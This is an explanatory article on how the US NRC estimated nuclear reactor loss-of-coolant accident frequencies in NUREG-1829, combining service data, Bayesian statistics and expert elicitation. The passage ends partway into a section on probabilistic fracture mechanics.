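# Estimating loss-of-coolant accident frequencies by combining service data with expert elicitation

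## Reactor pipe breaks and why their frequency had to be estimated

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) occurs when a breach in the pipes, vessels or fittings that hold a nuclear reactor's cooling water lets it escape faster than the plant's normal makeup system can replace it. US regulations require water-cooled power reactors to have an emergency system that can handle such a breach, up to the complete severing of the plant's largest coolant pipe. As of 2003, no reactor had ever had a break that severe, or even a medium-sized one, so nobody could work out the frequency by counting past breaks. That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began asking twelve specialists to estimate it from the service record and from calculations of how cracks grow. The NRC published the results in April 2008 as *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*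 (NUREG-1829).

### The accident and the rule

After a reactor shuts down and the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat for a long time. Water has to carry this decay heat away. If the water drains out, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes around the fuel, known as cladding, heat up and react with steam, producing hydrogen. Eventually the tubes lose their shape, and the core becomes hard to cool.

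The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) is the set of pumps, tanks and valves that puts water back into the reactor after a pipe break. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) sets out how well it must work. Plants show that they meet the criteria by calculation, because they can't break a main pipe at a working reactor to test the system. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Oxidation may consume at most 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen produced may be at most 1 percent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must last as long as the decay heat requires.

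US power reactors come in two types, and the NRC estimated break frequencies for each separately. In a boiling water reactor (BWR) the water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. A pressurized water reactor (PWR) keeps its water under enough pressure to stop it boiling and sends it through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator, where its heat boils a separate supply of water. Those tubes are also part of the coolant boundary, and they have ruptured often enough that counting past ruptures helps estimate how frequently they occur.

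10 CFR 50.46 requires a plant's owner to analyze enough breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be sure that the worst case is included. The largest break in the range is a complete severing of the largest pipe in the coolant system, with water pouring out of both ends. Engineers call this a double-ended guillotine break. Appendix K to Part 50, which sets out one accepted way of doing the analysis, requires the range to include instantaneous breaks of this kind. According to the NRC, the guillotine break of the largest pipe generally sets the limit for the analysis.

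The rule dates from January 1974. Even a year later, the industry had fewer than 200 reactor-years of operating experience, far too few to show that breaks of any particular size were rare enough to leave out. Designing for a break in the largest pipe avoided the need to know how often breaks of each size would occur.

It was also expensive. Engineers came to regard the full guillotine break as extremely unlikely, and the NRC conceded that designing and running plants around it takes resources that may be out of proportion to the risk. An advisory committee of the NRC supported work on a voluntary alternative in 2001. Pietrangelo (2002), writing on behalf of the nuclear industry, then petitioned for permission to use something other than the rupture of the largest pipe. The draft that followed, the NRC's *Risk-Informed Revision to Emergency Core Cooling Requirements*, would have split break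 sizes into two regions with different analysis rules, and the boundary between them got the name "transition break size". To place such a boundary one has to know how quickly breaks become rarer as they get bigger. (The largest-pipe requirement was still on the books in July 2026. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of that year, belongs to a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations.)

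### Six sizes of break

The federal definition of a LOCA mentions only pipe breaks. The NRC panel included any breach of the coolant boundary that leaks faster than normal makeup can replace the water. It sorted breaches by leak rate because plants respond differently to different flows. Earlier risk studies had three classes: small (100 to 1,500 gallons per minute), medium (1,500 to 5,000) and large (above 5,000). The panel kept those boundaries and added three more thresholds within the large class.

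Most of the panelists knew more about metal and cracks than about fluid flow and found it more natural to think about the size of the hole, so the NRC gave them a conversion from flow rate to the diameter of a round opening. At the top of the PWR range, for example, the conversion is based on an assumed flow of 641 gallons per minute through each square inch of opening. A flow of 500,000 gallons per minute therefore requires an opening of 780 square inches, or a circle a little over 31 inches across.

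| LOCA category | Flow above (gallons per minute) | Older class | BWR opening (inches) | PWR opening (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | small | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | 1,500 | medium | 1⅞ | 1⅝ |
| 3 | 5,000 | large | 3¼ | 3 |
| 4 | 25,000 | large | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 100,000 | large | 18 | 14 |
| 6 | 500,000 | large | 41 | 31 |

These sizes refer to the opening, which can differ in size from the pipe. A 14-inch opening could be a partial tear in a bigger pipe, a 14-inch pipe discharging from one end, or a completely severed pipe of about 10 inches discharging from both ends. Category 6 corresponds to the complete rupture of a PWR's hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water out of the reactor vessel. No BWR pipe can lose water that fast, so in a BWR a Category 6 break means the vessel itself has failed catastrophically.

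The categories are cumulative, so the frequency for Category 3 covers every break above 5,000 gallons per minute, including those in Categories 4 to 6. Subtracting one category's mean frequency from another's gives the mean frequency of breaks between their thresholds, but this doesn't work for medians or other percentiles.

### Reading an uncertain frequency

A frequency here is the expected number of breaks per reactor per calendar year. Four in a million (4 × 10⁻⁶) means one break every 250,000 years on average at a single plant, or one every 2,500 years across a fleet of a hundred. Nobody knows this frequency exactly, so the estimate is a probability distribution, which gives a weight to each value the frequency might have. Half the weight lies below the median and half above it. The true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the 5th percentile and a 5 percent chance of being above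 the 95th. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by probability.

When people are unsure about the order of magnitude, the usual choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows the ordinary bell curve. An error by a factor of ten upward is then as likely as an error by a factor of ten downward. If *m* is the median and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then:

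- 95th percentile = *m* × e^(1.645σ)
- 5th percentile = *m* ÷ e^(1.645σ)
- mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

The error factor, e^(1.645σ), is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. In a plain lognormal, it is also the ratio of the median to the 5th percentile.

If the median is 10⁻⁶ and the error factor is 10, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, σ is 1.40, and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. If the error factor rises to 100 and the median stays the same, the mean rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the median. (Beyond an error factor of about 224, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile.) Two experts can therefore agree on the median and still imply very different mean frequencies, just because one of them is less sure. This matters in practice because risk models generally use means.

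An expert may also be more uncertain in one direction than the other. The split lognormal distribution allows for this by joining two lognormal halves, each with its own error factor, at a shared median.

### The estimates that already existed

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the frequencies of events that upset a plant, such as pipe breaks, with the probabilities that safety systems fail, to estimate the frequencies of outcomes such as core damage. In a hypothetical example, if a large break happens four times in a million reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails once in a thousand demands, that sequence damages a core four times in a billion reactor-years. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a break frequency that is ten times too low makes the core damage frequency for that sequence ten times too low.

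By 2003 there were three main sets of estimates of break frequency. WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, relied mostly on failures in oil and gas pipelines. NUREG/CR-5750, *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1999 study by Poloski, Marksberry, Atwood and colleagues, derived its medium and large break frequencies from leaks in reactor piping. Bengt Lydell's 1999 study of Barsebäck-1, a single Swedish BWR, used an international database of pipe failures. The NRC compared the mean estimates from the three studies, given here in breaks per million reactor-years.

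| Reactor type | Study | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | WASH-1400 | 3,000 | 800 | 300 |
| BWR | NUREG/CR-5750 | 400 | 26 | 24 |
| BWR | Barsebäck-1 | no estimate | 34 | 8 |
| PWR | WASH-1400 | 3,000 | 800 | 300 |
| PWR | NUREG/CR-5750 | 400 | 30 | 3.6 |

Between 1975 and 1999, the estimated frequency of a large PWR break fell by a factor of more than eighty. Much of that fall comes from replacing pipeline data with reactor data. Gas pipelines aren't designed or inspected to nuclear standards, and external damage, such as from construction equipment, is the largest cause of their failures. The small-break estimate fell much less. The 1999 study got it by lowering the WASH-1400 figure to account for the years since then without a small break. For BWRs, large breaks are nearly as frequent as medium ones in NUREG/CR-5750 but only a quarter as frequent in Lydell. Individual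 cells in the table probably deserve little weight.

### Why the 1999 figures were not enough

Many plants' risk models used the NUREG/CR-5750 frequencies. The first problem with reusing them for the new rule was that the study's largest size class included every break with an equivalent diameter above 6 inches, while the largest pipe in most PWRs is about 30 inches across. A single frequency for that class mostly reflects the smaller pipes in the range, so it can't be used to decide whether the boundary should be at 8 inches or 20.

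The study also covered only pipes, but water can escape through a valve body, a steam generator tube, the reactor vessel head, or a control rod drive nozzle. The study's data ended in 1995, whereas a change in the rule would apply to plants that might run until they were 60 years old.

Meanwhile, new kinds of damage had turned up. In PWRs, inspectors were finding stress corrosion cracks (cracks that grow under stress in hot reactor water) in nickel-alloy welds and control rod drive nozzles. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, boric acid had corroded the steel of the vessel head. Hydrogen had exploded inside pipes at Hamaoka in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment* (2005) gave only two reasons for new estimates, that the earlier ones omitted degradation concerns and did not distinguish breaks above 6 inches.

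On 31 March 2003 the Commission, the appointed members who head the NRC, told its staff to produce new estimates. *Loss-of-Coolant Accident Break Frequencies for the Option III Risk-Informed Reevaluation* (Travers, 2004), a paper to the commissioners, listed the requirements. The staff were to use expert judgment to combine service history with insights from probabilistic fracture mechanics (simulation of how cracks grow until a pipe fails). The estimates had to cover other components as well as pipes, and to be "realistically conservative", with a margin for uncertainty. The staff could take credit for "leak before break", the tendency of a cracked pipe to leak noticeably before it breaks, only where a plant had a reliable means of detecting the leak. The Commission also wanted a new estimate every ten years and a review of new types of failure every five.

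The NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development*, the technical attachment to Travers's paper, gives two reasons for using expert judgment where data would normally be preferred. The service record contained no pipe-break LOCA, and fracture-mechanics predictions of LOCA frequencies commonly varied by five orders of magnitude or more. Neither method was enough to estimate the frequencies alone, though each provided information the other lacked. The attachment also notes that engineers already make such estimates informally, from experience. A formal elicitation has them follow a fixed procedure and record their numbers, ranges and reasons.

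### What the numbers cover

The estimates are averages for the US fleet, with one set for BWRs and one for PWRs. The NRC told its experts that if one vendor's design seemed more prone to breaks and about twenty PWRs shared it, they should reflect that in both the estimate and the range around it. They were to ignore a feature shared by only one or two plants. The frequency at a particular plant may therefore fall outside the range of the generic estimates.

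The estimates apply to passive components, such as pipes, vessels, nozzles and steam generator tubes, which have no moving parts and no routine maintenance schedule. The study excludes pump seals and valves that stick open because they fail often enough for their frequency to be calculated from ordinary records. A user who wants the total risk has to add that frequency. The study also excludes breaks that operators can isolate and damage that begins elsewhere in the plant, such as when a crane drops its load.

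The loads are those of normal operation: pressure, heat, residual stresses from welding, and temperature changes during heating and cooling. The study explicitly addresses only loading events that occur more than about once a century. This excludes earthquakes and severe water hammer (a violent pressure surge in a pipe), whose effects depend heavily on the individual plant and which many of the panelists lacked the expertise to assess. The omission of earthquakes is more serious. Travers noted that earlier evaluations had found that earthquakes caused few large pipe breaks, but those evaluations had not explicitly considered pipes that were already degraded. The NRC addressed that question in a separate study published in February 2008.

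The experts gave estimates for three plant ages: 25 years, roughly the fleet average at the time; 40 years, when the original licenses run out; and 60 years, the end of a renewed license. The NRC did not specify whether the 40-year and 60-year estimates meant the frequency in that year or an average over the preceding period. It considered the difference unimportant because it expected frequencies to change slowly.

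The estimates assume that plants will keep operating much as they have in the past. They make no allowance for large increases in a reactor's power output, which could change temperatures and flow rates enough to make past experience a weaker guide to future breaks. They also assume that plants follow the applicable codes. The study excludes counterfeit materials, skipped inspections and blatant departures from approved operation, on the expectation that regulators will catch them. This exclusion is incomplete, as the NRC acknowledges. Some failures in the service record resulted from poor practice, so extrapolating from the record assumes that such failures will continue at about the same rate.

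## Estimating from operating experience when no large break has occurred

Before the panel gave its estimates, two of its members calculated break frequencies from the service record. William Galyean, of the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, divided the total frequency for a whole reactor among its parts, while Bengt Lydell, of ERIN Consulting, added up the frequencies for individual welds. Their results and two sets of fracture-mechanics calculations served as "base cases", which were worked examples for a few fully specified pipes that the other experts could compare everything else to.

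Both men had to reason from cracks and small leaks, which required assumptions that matter at least as much as the data.

### Counting ruptures that have happened

Four steam generator tube ruptures in 1,133 reactor-years give a frequency of 4 ÷ 1,133, or 3.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. This is about one rupture every 280 years at a single plant.

To put a range around that figure, a statistician can treat the ruptures as independent events that happen at a constant rate. Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which gives a weight to each possible rate before anyone looks at the record. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that such a rate would have produced the record. The result is the posterior distribution. Someone who knows very little beforehand will often choose the Jeffreys prior, in which the weight is proportional to one over the square root of the rate.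 Its effect is to add half an event to the count:

- mean rate = (number of events + ½) ÷ reactor-years

For the tubes, this gives 4.5 ÷ 1,133, or 4.0 × 10⁻³. A flat prior, which gives every rate the same weight, adds a whole event to the count and raises the estimate to 4.4 × 10⁻³. With four ruptures on record, the choice of prior makes very little difference.

The NRC was less sure that the past rate would continue, because plants had been replacing their steam generators and the chemistry of the water on both sides of the tubes had changed. It therefore asked the experts about tubes as well.

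### A rate from zero breaks

By 24 April 2003, US reactors had run for 2,647 reactor-years without a Category 1 LOCA, excluding steam generator tube ruptures, which the study assessed separately. Dividing the number of events by the reactor-years would therefore give a frequency of zero, which nobody considers correct.

In an appendix to the NRC study, Galyean handled the absence of observed breaks with a Bayesian update of a "non-informative" prior. His percentiles match those from the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1 ÷ √*f* for a break rate *f*. The probability of seeing no breaks in *T* reactor-years is e^(−*fT*). Multiplying this by the prior gives a posterior proportional to e^(−*fT*) ÷ √*f*, which has a mean of 0.5 ÷ *T*. For the 2,647 reactor-years in the study, the mean is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or about one break every 5,300 reactor-years.

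The table compares tube ruptures with other breaks, in events per 10,000 reactor-years. The third row is Galyean's own result.

| Record | Prior | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tube ruptures in 1,133 years | Jeffreys | 15 | 37 | 40 | 75 |
| 4 tube ruptures in 1,133 years | flat | 17 | 41 | 44 | 81 |
| 0 other breaks in 2,647 years | Jeffreys | 0.0074 | 0.86 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
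| 0 other breaks in 2,647 years | flat | 0.19 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 11 |

With no events, switching to the flat prior doubles the mean, triples the median and raises the 5th percentile by a factor of 26. The 95th percentile rises by only about half, because the record limits how high the frequency can plausibly be. At a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no breaks in 2,647 reactor-years. The record is therefore good evidence that Category 1 breaks are rarer than about one in a thousand reactor-years, but the estimate of how much rarer depends almost entirely on the prior.

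Because of the half event, the estimate also depends on how the data are pooled. Galyean pooled BWRs and PWRs, reasoning that zero breaks in each gave no evidence that their frequencies differed. If he had split the record into two equal halves, each half would have received its own half event, and each estimate would have been twice the pooled one. One actual break would have tripled the mean. Each additional year without a break lowers the estimate, even if the pipes are in no better condition than the year before.

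### Dividing the total among components

Galyean divided this total up by assuming that a component's share of past cracks and leaks is also its share of future LOCAs.

He took the cracks and leaks from the licensee event reports that plants filed with the NRC for 1990 to 2002. After he excluded steam generator tubes, 276 events remained for PWRs, 24 of them in pipes. He therefore assigned pipes 9 percent of the total frequency, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and other components 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. For BWRs, pipes and other components had 30 events each, so he assigned 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ to each.

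Galyean then used SLAP, a database of pipe failures, to divide the pipe frequency among systems. The PWR hot legs had about 5 of the 545 PWR events, so their share was a little under 1 percent of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Instrument lines, which are mostly thin, accounted for more than a quarter.

He lowered the frequency by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2, for each step up in break size from Category 1. The rounded multipliers for the six categories are 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003. The hot-leg frequency for Category 5 is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

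There are physical reasons to expect such a decline. Small pipes have joints, such as compression fittings and socket welds, that large pipes don't. A crack of a given length takes up more of a small pipe's circumference. Inspectors probably also examine large pipes more closely. But none of these reasons gives a factor of 3.2, and Galyean's main support for that number was that analysts had been using a similar one since WASH-1400.

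Shares are useful because they don't require complete data. If the reports miss half of the leaks everywhere, the shares stay the same. But the estimates do depend on whether a crack in one component is as likely to lead to a LOCA as a crack in another, and whether the same six multipliers suit both.

The PWR reactor vessel had 173 of the 252 non-pipe events, and 153 of those were stress corrosion cracking. Galyean's calculation therefore gives the vessel a Category 1 frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and, after the last multiplier, a Category 6 frequency of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. The Category 6 frequency for all PWR pipes together is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than a thousand times lower. Most of the cracks were probably in the vessel's small nozzles, given what inspectors were finding at the time. If so, they are weak evidence about the vessel itself breaking open.

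The pipe figure isn't much better founded. The whole 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ comes from two recorded events, one in the cold leg and one at the reactor head. The hot leg contributes nothing, although its complete rupture is supposed to represent Category 6. Galyean's table lists its largest diameter as 25.6 inches, which is too small for a Category 6 opening.

### From leaks to breaks

The 1999 study NUREG/CR-5750, of which Galyean was a co-author, made more direct use of leaks for its medium and large breaks. Its formula was:

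- frequency of breaks = frequency of leaks × probability that a leaking pipe breaks

The NRC pointed out that the coolant pipes had leaked several times but never broken, so analysts could estimate the leak frequency from the service record and needed another source only for the probability of a break given a leak.

Leak data improve on the zero-event estimate only when combined with further knowledge of how leaking pipes behave. Suppose the record contains *n* leaks and no breaks in *T* reactor-years. The leak frequency is *n* ÷ *T*, and with a Jeffreys prior, the estimated probability that a leak becomes a break is ½ ÷ (*n* + 1). Their product is very close to ½ ÷ *T*, which is Galyean's estimate, however many leaks there were.

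NUREG/CR-5750 took that knowledge from a 1990 paper by Beliczey and Schulz, who had combined operating experience with fracture mechanics. Their rule is:

- probability of a break, given a leak = 2.5 ÷ pipe diameter in millimeters

The idea behind it is that a crack or leak becomes detectable at roughly the same size in any pipe. In a large pipe, a crack of that size takes up a smaller part of the circumference, so more sound metal remains. Suppose that pipes of two sizes each leak once in a thousand reactor-years:

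| Pipe diameter | Leak frequency | Probability of a break, given a leak | Break frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm (about 4 inches) | 10⁻³ | 0.025 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 700 mm (about 28 inches) | 10⁻³ | 0.0036 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The larger pipe has seven times the diameter and a seventh of the break frequency.

Beliczey and Schulz worked from fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loading. Galyean acknowledged that their numbers don't suit every kind of damage or every system, although analysts had applied them widely. He also cited the rule in support of his half-order steps, but the two agree only roughly. If one treats each category's opening size as the pipe diameter, the rule gives a drop by a factor of about 60 between a half-inch opening and a 31-inch one, while Galyean's multipliers give a factor of about 300.

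### Lydell's weld-by-weld method

Lydell applied the same formula to individual welds, which is where most of the relevant cracking had occurred. One of his base cases was the recirculation system of a BWR, whose large pipes and pumps drive water through the core. The calculation for a single weld between an elbow and a 28-inch pipe goes like this:

1. Count past leaks. Lydell's database, PIPExp, contained 44 cracks through the full wall of recirculation pipes of the older, crack-prone steel. He divided such counts by the number of weld-years (one weld in service for one year) and adjusted for the type of weld. For this weld the starting rate was 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ leaks per year.
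2. Update the rate with later experience. After plants took measures against the cracking, comparable welds went 9,450 weld-years without a leak. The Bayesian update lowered the rate to about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, including an allowance for the weld count being half as large again or half as large.
3. Estimate the chance that a small leak becomes one beyond the plant's permitted limit. Small BWR pipes had had 42 through-wall cracks and no large leaks. With a Jeffreys prior, that gives 0.5 ÷ 43, or 0.012, for a pipe 25 mm across. Lydell scaled this down with diameter and got about 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the 28-inch pipe.
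4. Estimate the chance that an unusual load, such as a pressure surge, then tears the pipe open to a given size. Lydell's middle values ran from 0.5 for Category 1 down to 0.01 for Category 5 and 0.005 for Category 6.

For a Category 5 break at this weld, the product is 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Lydell did this for all 122 welds in the system, drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times to get a distribution. The mean frequency for the whole system was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for Category 1 and 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Category 5.

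Step 1 adjusts the leak rate for weld type. In the 12-inch pipes, for example, welds between an elbow and a straight pipe made up 36 percent of the welds but 60 percent of the failures, so their leak rate was 60 ÷ 36, or 1.7 times the average. This detail is the method's main advantage over Galyean's, because an engineer can count the welds of each type on a plant's drawings and calculate a frequency for that plant.

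The method outlived the study. Olsson, Persson Sunde and Andersson (2014), in *Development of Feedwater Line & Main Steam Line Break Initiating Event Frequencies*, used a later form of it at the Ringhals plant in Sweden, to replace figures that went back to WASH-1400. Their leak rates depend on the type of damage as well as the type of weld, and they add a factor for inspection:

- break frequency for one weld = sum, over types of damage, of leak rate × probability of a break of that size given a leak × inspection factor

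They then multiply by the number of welds of each type and add up the results.

Despite this detail, much of the answer is judgment. For the 28-inch pipe, Lydell's probability in step 3 is about a sixth of what the Beliczey and Schulz rule gives, even though he was estimating the chance of a much smaller event than a full break. According to the minutes in the NRC study, the panel generally considered step 4 "very subjective". Lydell supported the bottom of the scale by noting that two of 411 recorded water hammers, or about 0.005, had severely overloaded a pipe. Panelists Bruce Bishop and Guy DeBoo replied that a plant with so many water hammers would probably have redesigned its pipes.

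Some pipes had almost no service data. The surge line, which connects a PWR's hot leg to the tank that controls its pressure, had no recorded cracks in the relevant designs, so Lydell assumed a mean leak rate of one per million weld-years, with the 95th percentile a hundred times the median, and then followed the same steps. The resulting Category 5 frequency, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, mostly reflects that assumption.

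Lydell also tested how much additional events would change the recirculation result. One additional small leak in a 28-inch weld between 1988 and 2002 would have raised the Category 1 frequency by 6 percent, while one leak of 10 to 100 gallons per minute would have raised it by 58 percent. He noted that these figures do not account for the repairs and new rules that would certainly have followed.

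### Breaks without a warning leak

A method that starts from leak data cannot account for pipes that break without leaking first. In 1986, an 18-inch elbow in the feedwater system at Surry 2, a PWR in Virginia, ruptured after fast-flowing water had thinned its wall. This process, called flow-accelerated corrosion, can weaken a wide area of pipe at once, so a small hole may not form first. The hydrogen explosions at Hamaoka and Brunsbüttel also burst pipes that had not leaked.

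None of these was a LOCA. The Surry elbow was on the secondary side, outside the coolant boundary. The Hamaoka pipe burst during a test of an emergency injection system, and at Brunsbüttel an isolation valve separated the burst section from the reactor vessel. Lydell judged that flow-accelerated corrosion wasn't a significant threat to the BWR feedwater pipes inside the boundary, given their layout and operating conditions.

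The wider record gives him some support. Lydell plotted about 7,200 pipe failures from almost 9,000 reactor-years worldwide. The only ones as severe as a double-ended break were in pipes not built to the nuclear code. In coolant-boundary pipes, leaks above 10 gallons per minute came mainly from small-diameter lines. The breaks without warning are therefore evidence that such breaks can happen in nuclear plants, but weaker evidence of how often they happen in coolant-boundary pipes. They still make the leak-based estimate too low by some unknown amount.

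Gery Wilkowski, another panelist, said at the panel's meeting that a crack that goes through the wall and leaks is easy to detect, and that the plant will shut down and repair it. He said the greater danger is a crack that spreads a long way around the inner surface before it gets through the wall anywhere, because very little metal then holds the pipe together. Lydell's leak rates left out surface cracks that inspectors had found before they leaked, although BWR pipes had about 7.6 cracks for every through-wall leak.

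If Wilkowski is right, a count of leaks includes cracks that turned out to be harmless. Lydell considered using every crack as a precursor. He expected the conditional probabilities to be close to those he already had, but stressed that his model was statistical and didn't represent how a crack grows under load.

### Gaps in the databases

Pipe failure databases rely on people finding old reports and entering them. PIPExp, the database behind Lydell's work, began as a Swedish regulator's project. It had 2,291 records at the end of 1998 and 3,417 a year later. The world's reactors can't have had more than 1,100 new pipe failures in one year, so most of the added records must describe older events. By June 2004 there were 4,586 records, and ten years later Olsson and colleagues reported more than 8,820.

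Quality also improved, with the number of unvalidated records falling from 1,034, or 45 percent, in 1998 to 203 by 2004. Errors remained, however, in a list of significant failures in Lydell's appendix, which was drawn from an international version of the database. The list dates the Hamaoka explosion to November 2002 and the Brunsbüttel failure to December 2002, but the press notice on Hamaoka is dated 8 November 2001, and *Nucleonics Week* had covered Brunsbüttel by March 2002.

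The other panelists also couldn't look through PIPExp during the elicitation because it was proprietary. They could use SLAP, which had about half as many entries and stopped at the end of 1998.

Leaks missing from a database lower the estimated leak frequency in proportion to the share missing. If the database contains only half of the relevant leaks, the estimated break frequency is half what it should be, provided the conditional probability comes from another source. This error is the same size as the one from choosing a different prior for zero events, and it is small compared with the uncertainty in the conditional probability.

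Uneven reporting is a bigger problem for Galyean's method than incomplete reporting, because the method needs consistent data. When one component starts to crack, regulators order more inspections of it, inspectors find more cracks, and its share of the total rises. This increase reflects both real cracking and the extra inspections.

### Rates that change

All of these calculations treat the rate as constant, at least within the period they cover. The history of stress corrosion in BWRs is the clearest case of the rate changing.

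The cracks formed along the boundaries between metal grains, close to the welds in stainless steel pipes. According to the NRC, it took two or three years in the early 1980s to discover the problem and its extent, and another two or three to develop and install remedies. Over about four years, plants found cracks at roughly ten times the earlier rate. They replaced pipes with ones made of a more resistant steel, changed the water chemistry and laid extra weld metal over cracked joints. The rate then fell below its pre-1980 level.

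The panel's minutes include a comparison of the two steels. Pipes of the old steel had 127 cracks or leaks in 550 years of operation, or 0.23 per year. Pipes of the new steel had 3 in 410 years, or 0.007 per year. Pooling them gives 130 in 960 years, or 0.14 per year, which is about twenty times the rate for the new pipes and little more than half the rate for the old ones. The water chemistry was changing over the same period, so not all of the improvement is due to the steel. Some panelists also noted that plants had replaced the smaller recirculation pipes but had left the 28-inch ones in place.

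Lydell's list of 28 through-wall cracks in recirculation pipes shows the clustering clearly. Twenty-six were detected from 1982 to 1986. Ten of those were detected on just two dates, 18 July 1985 and 9 January 1986, with five cracks at each of the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina. The cracks must have been growing for some time before they were detected. Cracks that are found five at a time aren't independent events, so the simple formula for the range around a count gives a range that is too narrow.

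Galyean and Lydell both tried to correct for this. Galyean used only BWR data from after 1985 when he divided the frequency by type of damage. Lydell used data from the years of heavy cracking as his prior and data from the later years, when there was less cracking, as new evidence. He concluded that better water chemistry and reinforced welds had together lowered leak rates by about a factor of ten. These corrections were possible because the remedies were by then nearly twenty years old.

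Stress corrosion in nickel-alloy welds can take many years to start and then progress quickly, and PWR plants had only recently begun to find it in 2003. Lydell's evidence for the large PWR pipes was cracks at three reactors. A PWR average up to 2003 could therefore easily be too low for the future, unlike a BWR average that includes the early 1980s, which is probably too high.

The estimates for 40 and 60 years of operation depend more on assumptions about future damage and remedies than on the service record. Galyean told the panel that he had no strong technical basis for extending his figures, and he kept them constant, assuming that new damage and new remedies would cancel out. Lydell tried two approaches for the BWR recirculation pipes. In one, he assumed that no more welds would leak, and the Category 1 frequency fell from 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ at 25 years to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ at 60. He called that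 assumption "purely speculative".

His other approach was a Markov model, in which each weld moves between four states (sound, cracked, leaking and badly leaking) and inspection and repair can return it to the sound state. The frequency in this model doubled to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ by year 60. His two estimates differ by a factor of almost seven, although both used the same service record.

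## Calculating break frequencies from fracture mechanics

Probabilistic fracture mechanics (PFM) uses the physics of cracking to calculate how often pipes should break, so it can give a frequency even when no pipe has broken. A computer simulates the same weld many times, with different starting cracks and material properties, and counts how often the weld breaks. Two panelists, David Harris of Engineering Mechanics Technology and Vic Chapman, applied the method to the base cases whose frequencies Galyean and Lydell had estimated from the service record. For one nozzle, Harris's frequency was about nine million times Chapman's.

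### From a flaw to a break probability

Harris used a code called PRAISE, which had grown over some twenty years with NRC support. Harris, Dedhia and Lu, in *Theoretical and User's Manual for pc-PRAISE*, had documented a version for personal computers. His appendix to the NRC study describes the calculation for a single weld, which goes roughly like this:

1. Start a crack. The weld may contain a flaw from manufacture, in which case the code draws its depth and shape at random. Otherwise the code calculates when a new crack forms. New fatigue cracks start 3 mm deep.
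2. Grow the crack. Each heating and cooling cycle, or each hour under stress in corrosive water, extends it a little. For stress corrosion in a nickel-alloy weld, Harris used the rule: growth rate = *C* × *K*^1.16. *K* measures how strongly the load concentrates at the tip of the crack, and *C* is a random number whose 95th percentile is about fifty times its 5th.
3. Give inspectors a chance to find it. The probability of missing a crack falls as the crack deepens. For "good" inspection of stress corrosion in stainless steel, Harris's formula gives a 55 percent chance of missing a crack 40 percent of the way through the wall, and a 15 percent chance at 80 percent.
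4. Calculate the leak. Once the crack is through the wall, the code works out how wide it opens and how much water escapes. Harris assumed that the plant would immediately find and repair anything leaking more than 5 gallons per minute.
5. Check whether the pipe breaks. In a tough metal, this happens when the stress on the remaining sound metal reaches the level at which it flows like putty. In a less tough metal, the crack can tear open sooner.

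For a complete break in tough metal, the fifth step comes down to one formula:

- share of the circumference cracked at the moment of the break = 1 − (stress from pressure and weight ÷ flow stress)

In the PWR surge line this gives 91 percent. A leaking crack must therefore grow much more before the pipe breaks, and most of the model is devoted to calculating how often a crack grows that far without anyone finding it.

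The share of simulated welds that have exceeded a given leak rate by time *t* is the cumulative probability *P*(*t*). The average frequency between two times is then:

- frequency = [*P*(*t*₂) − *P*(*t*₁)] ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Each of the two most highly stressed welds in the 12-inch BWR recirculation pipes had a 0.143 probability of leaking more than 100 gallons per minute within 25 years, or 0.0057 per year. Together, they give a frequency of 0.0114 per year of operation. Reactors run for about 80 percent of the year, so the frequency per calendar year is 0.0091, which is nearly all of Harris's Category 1 estimate for the system.

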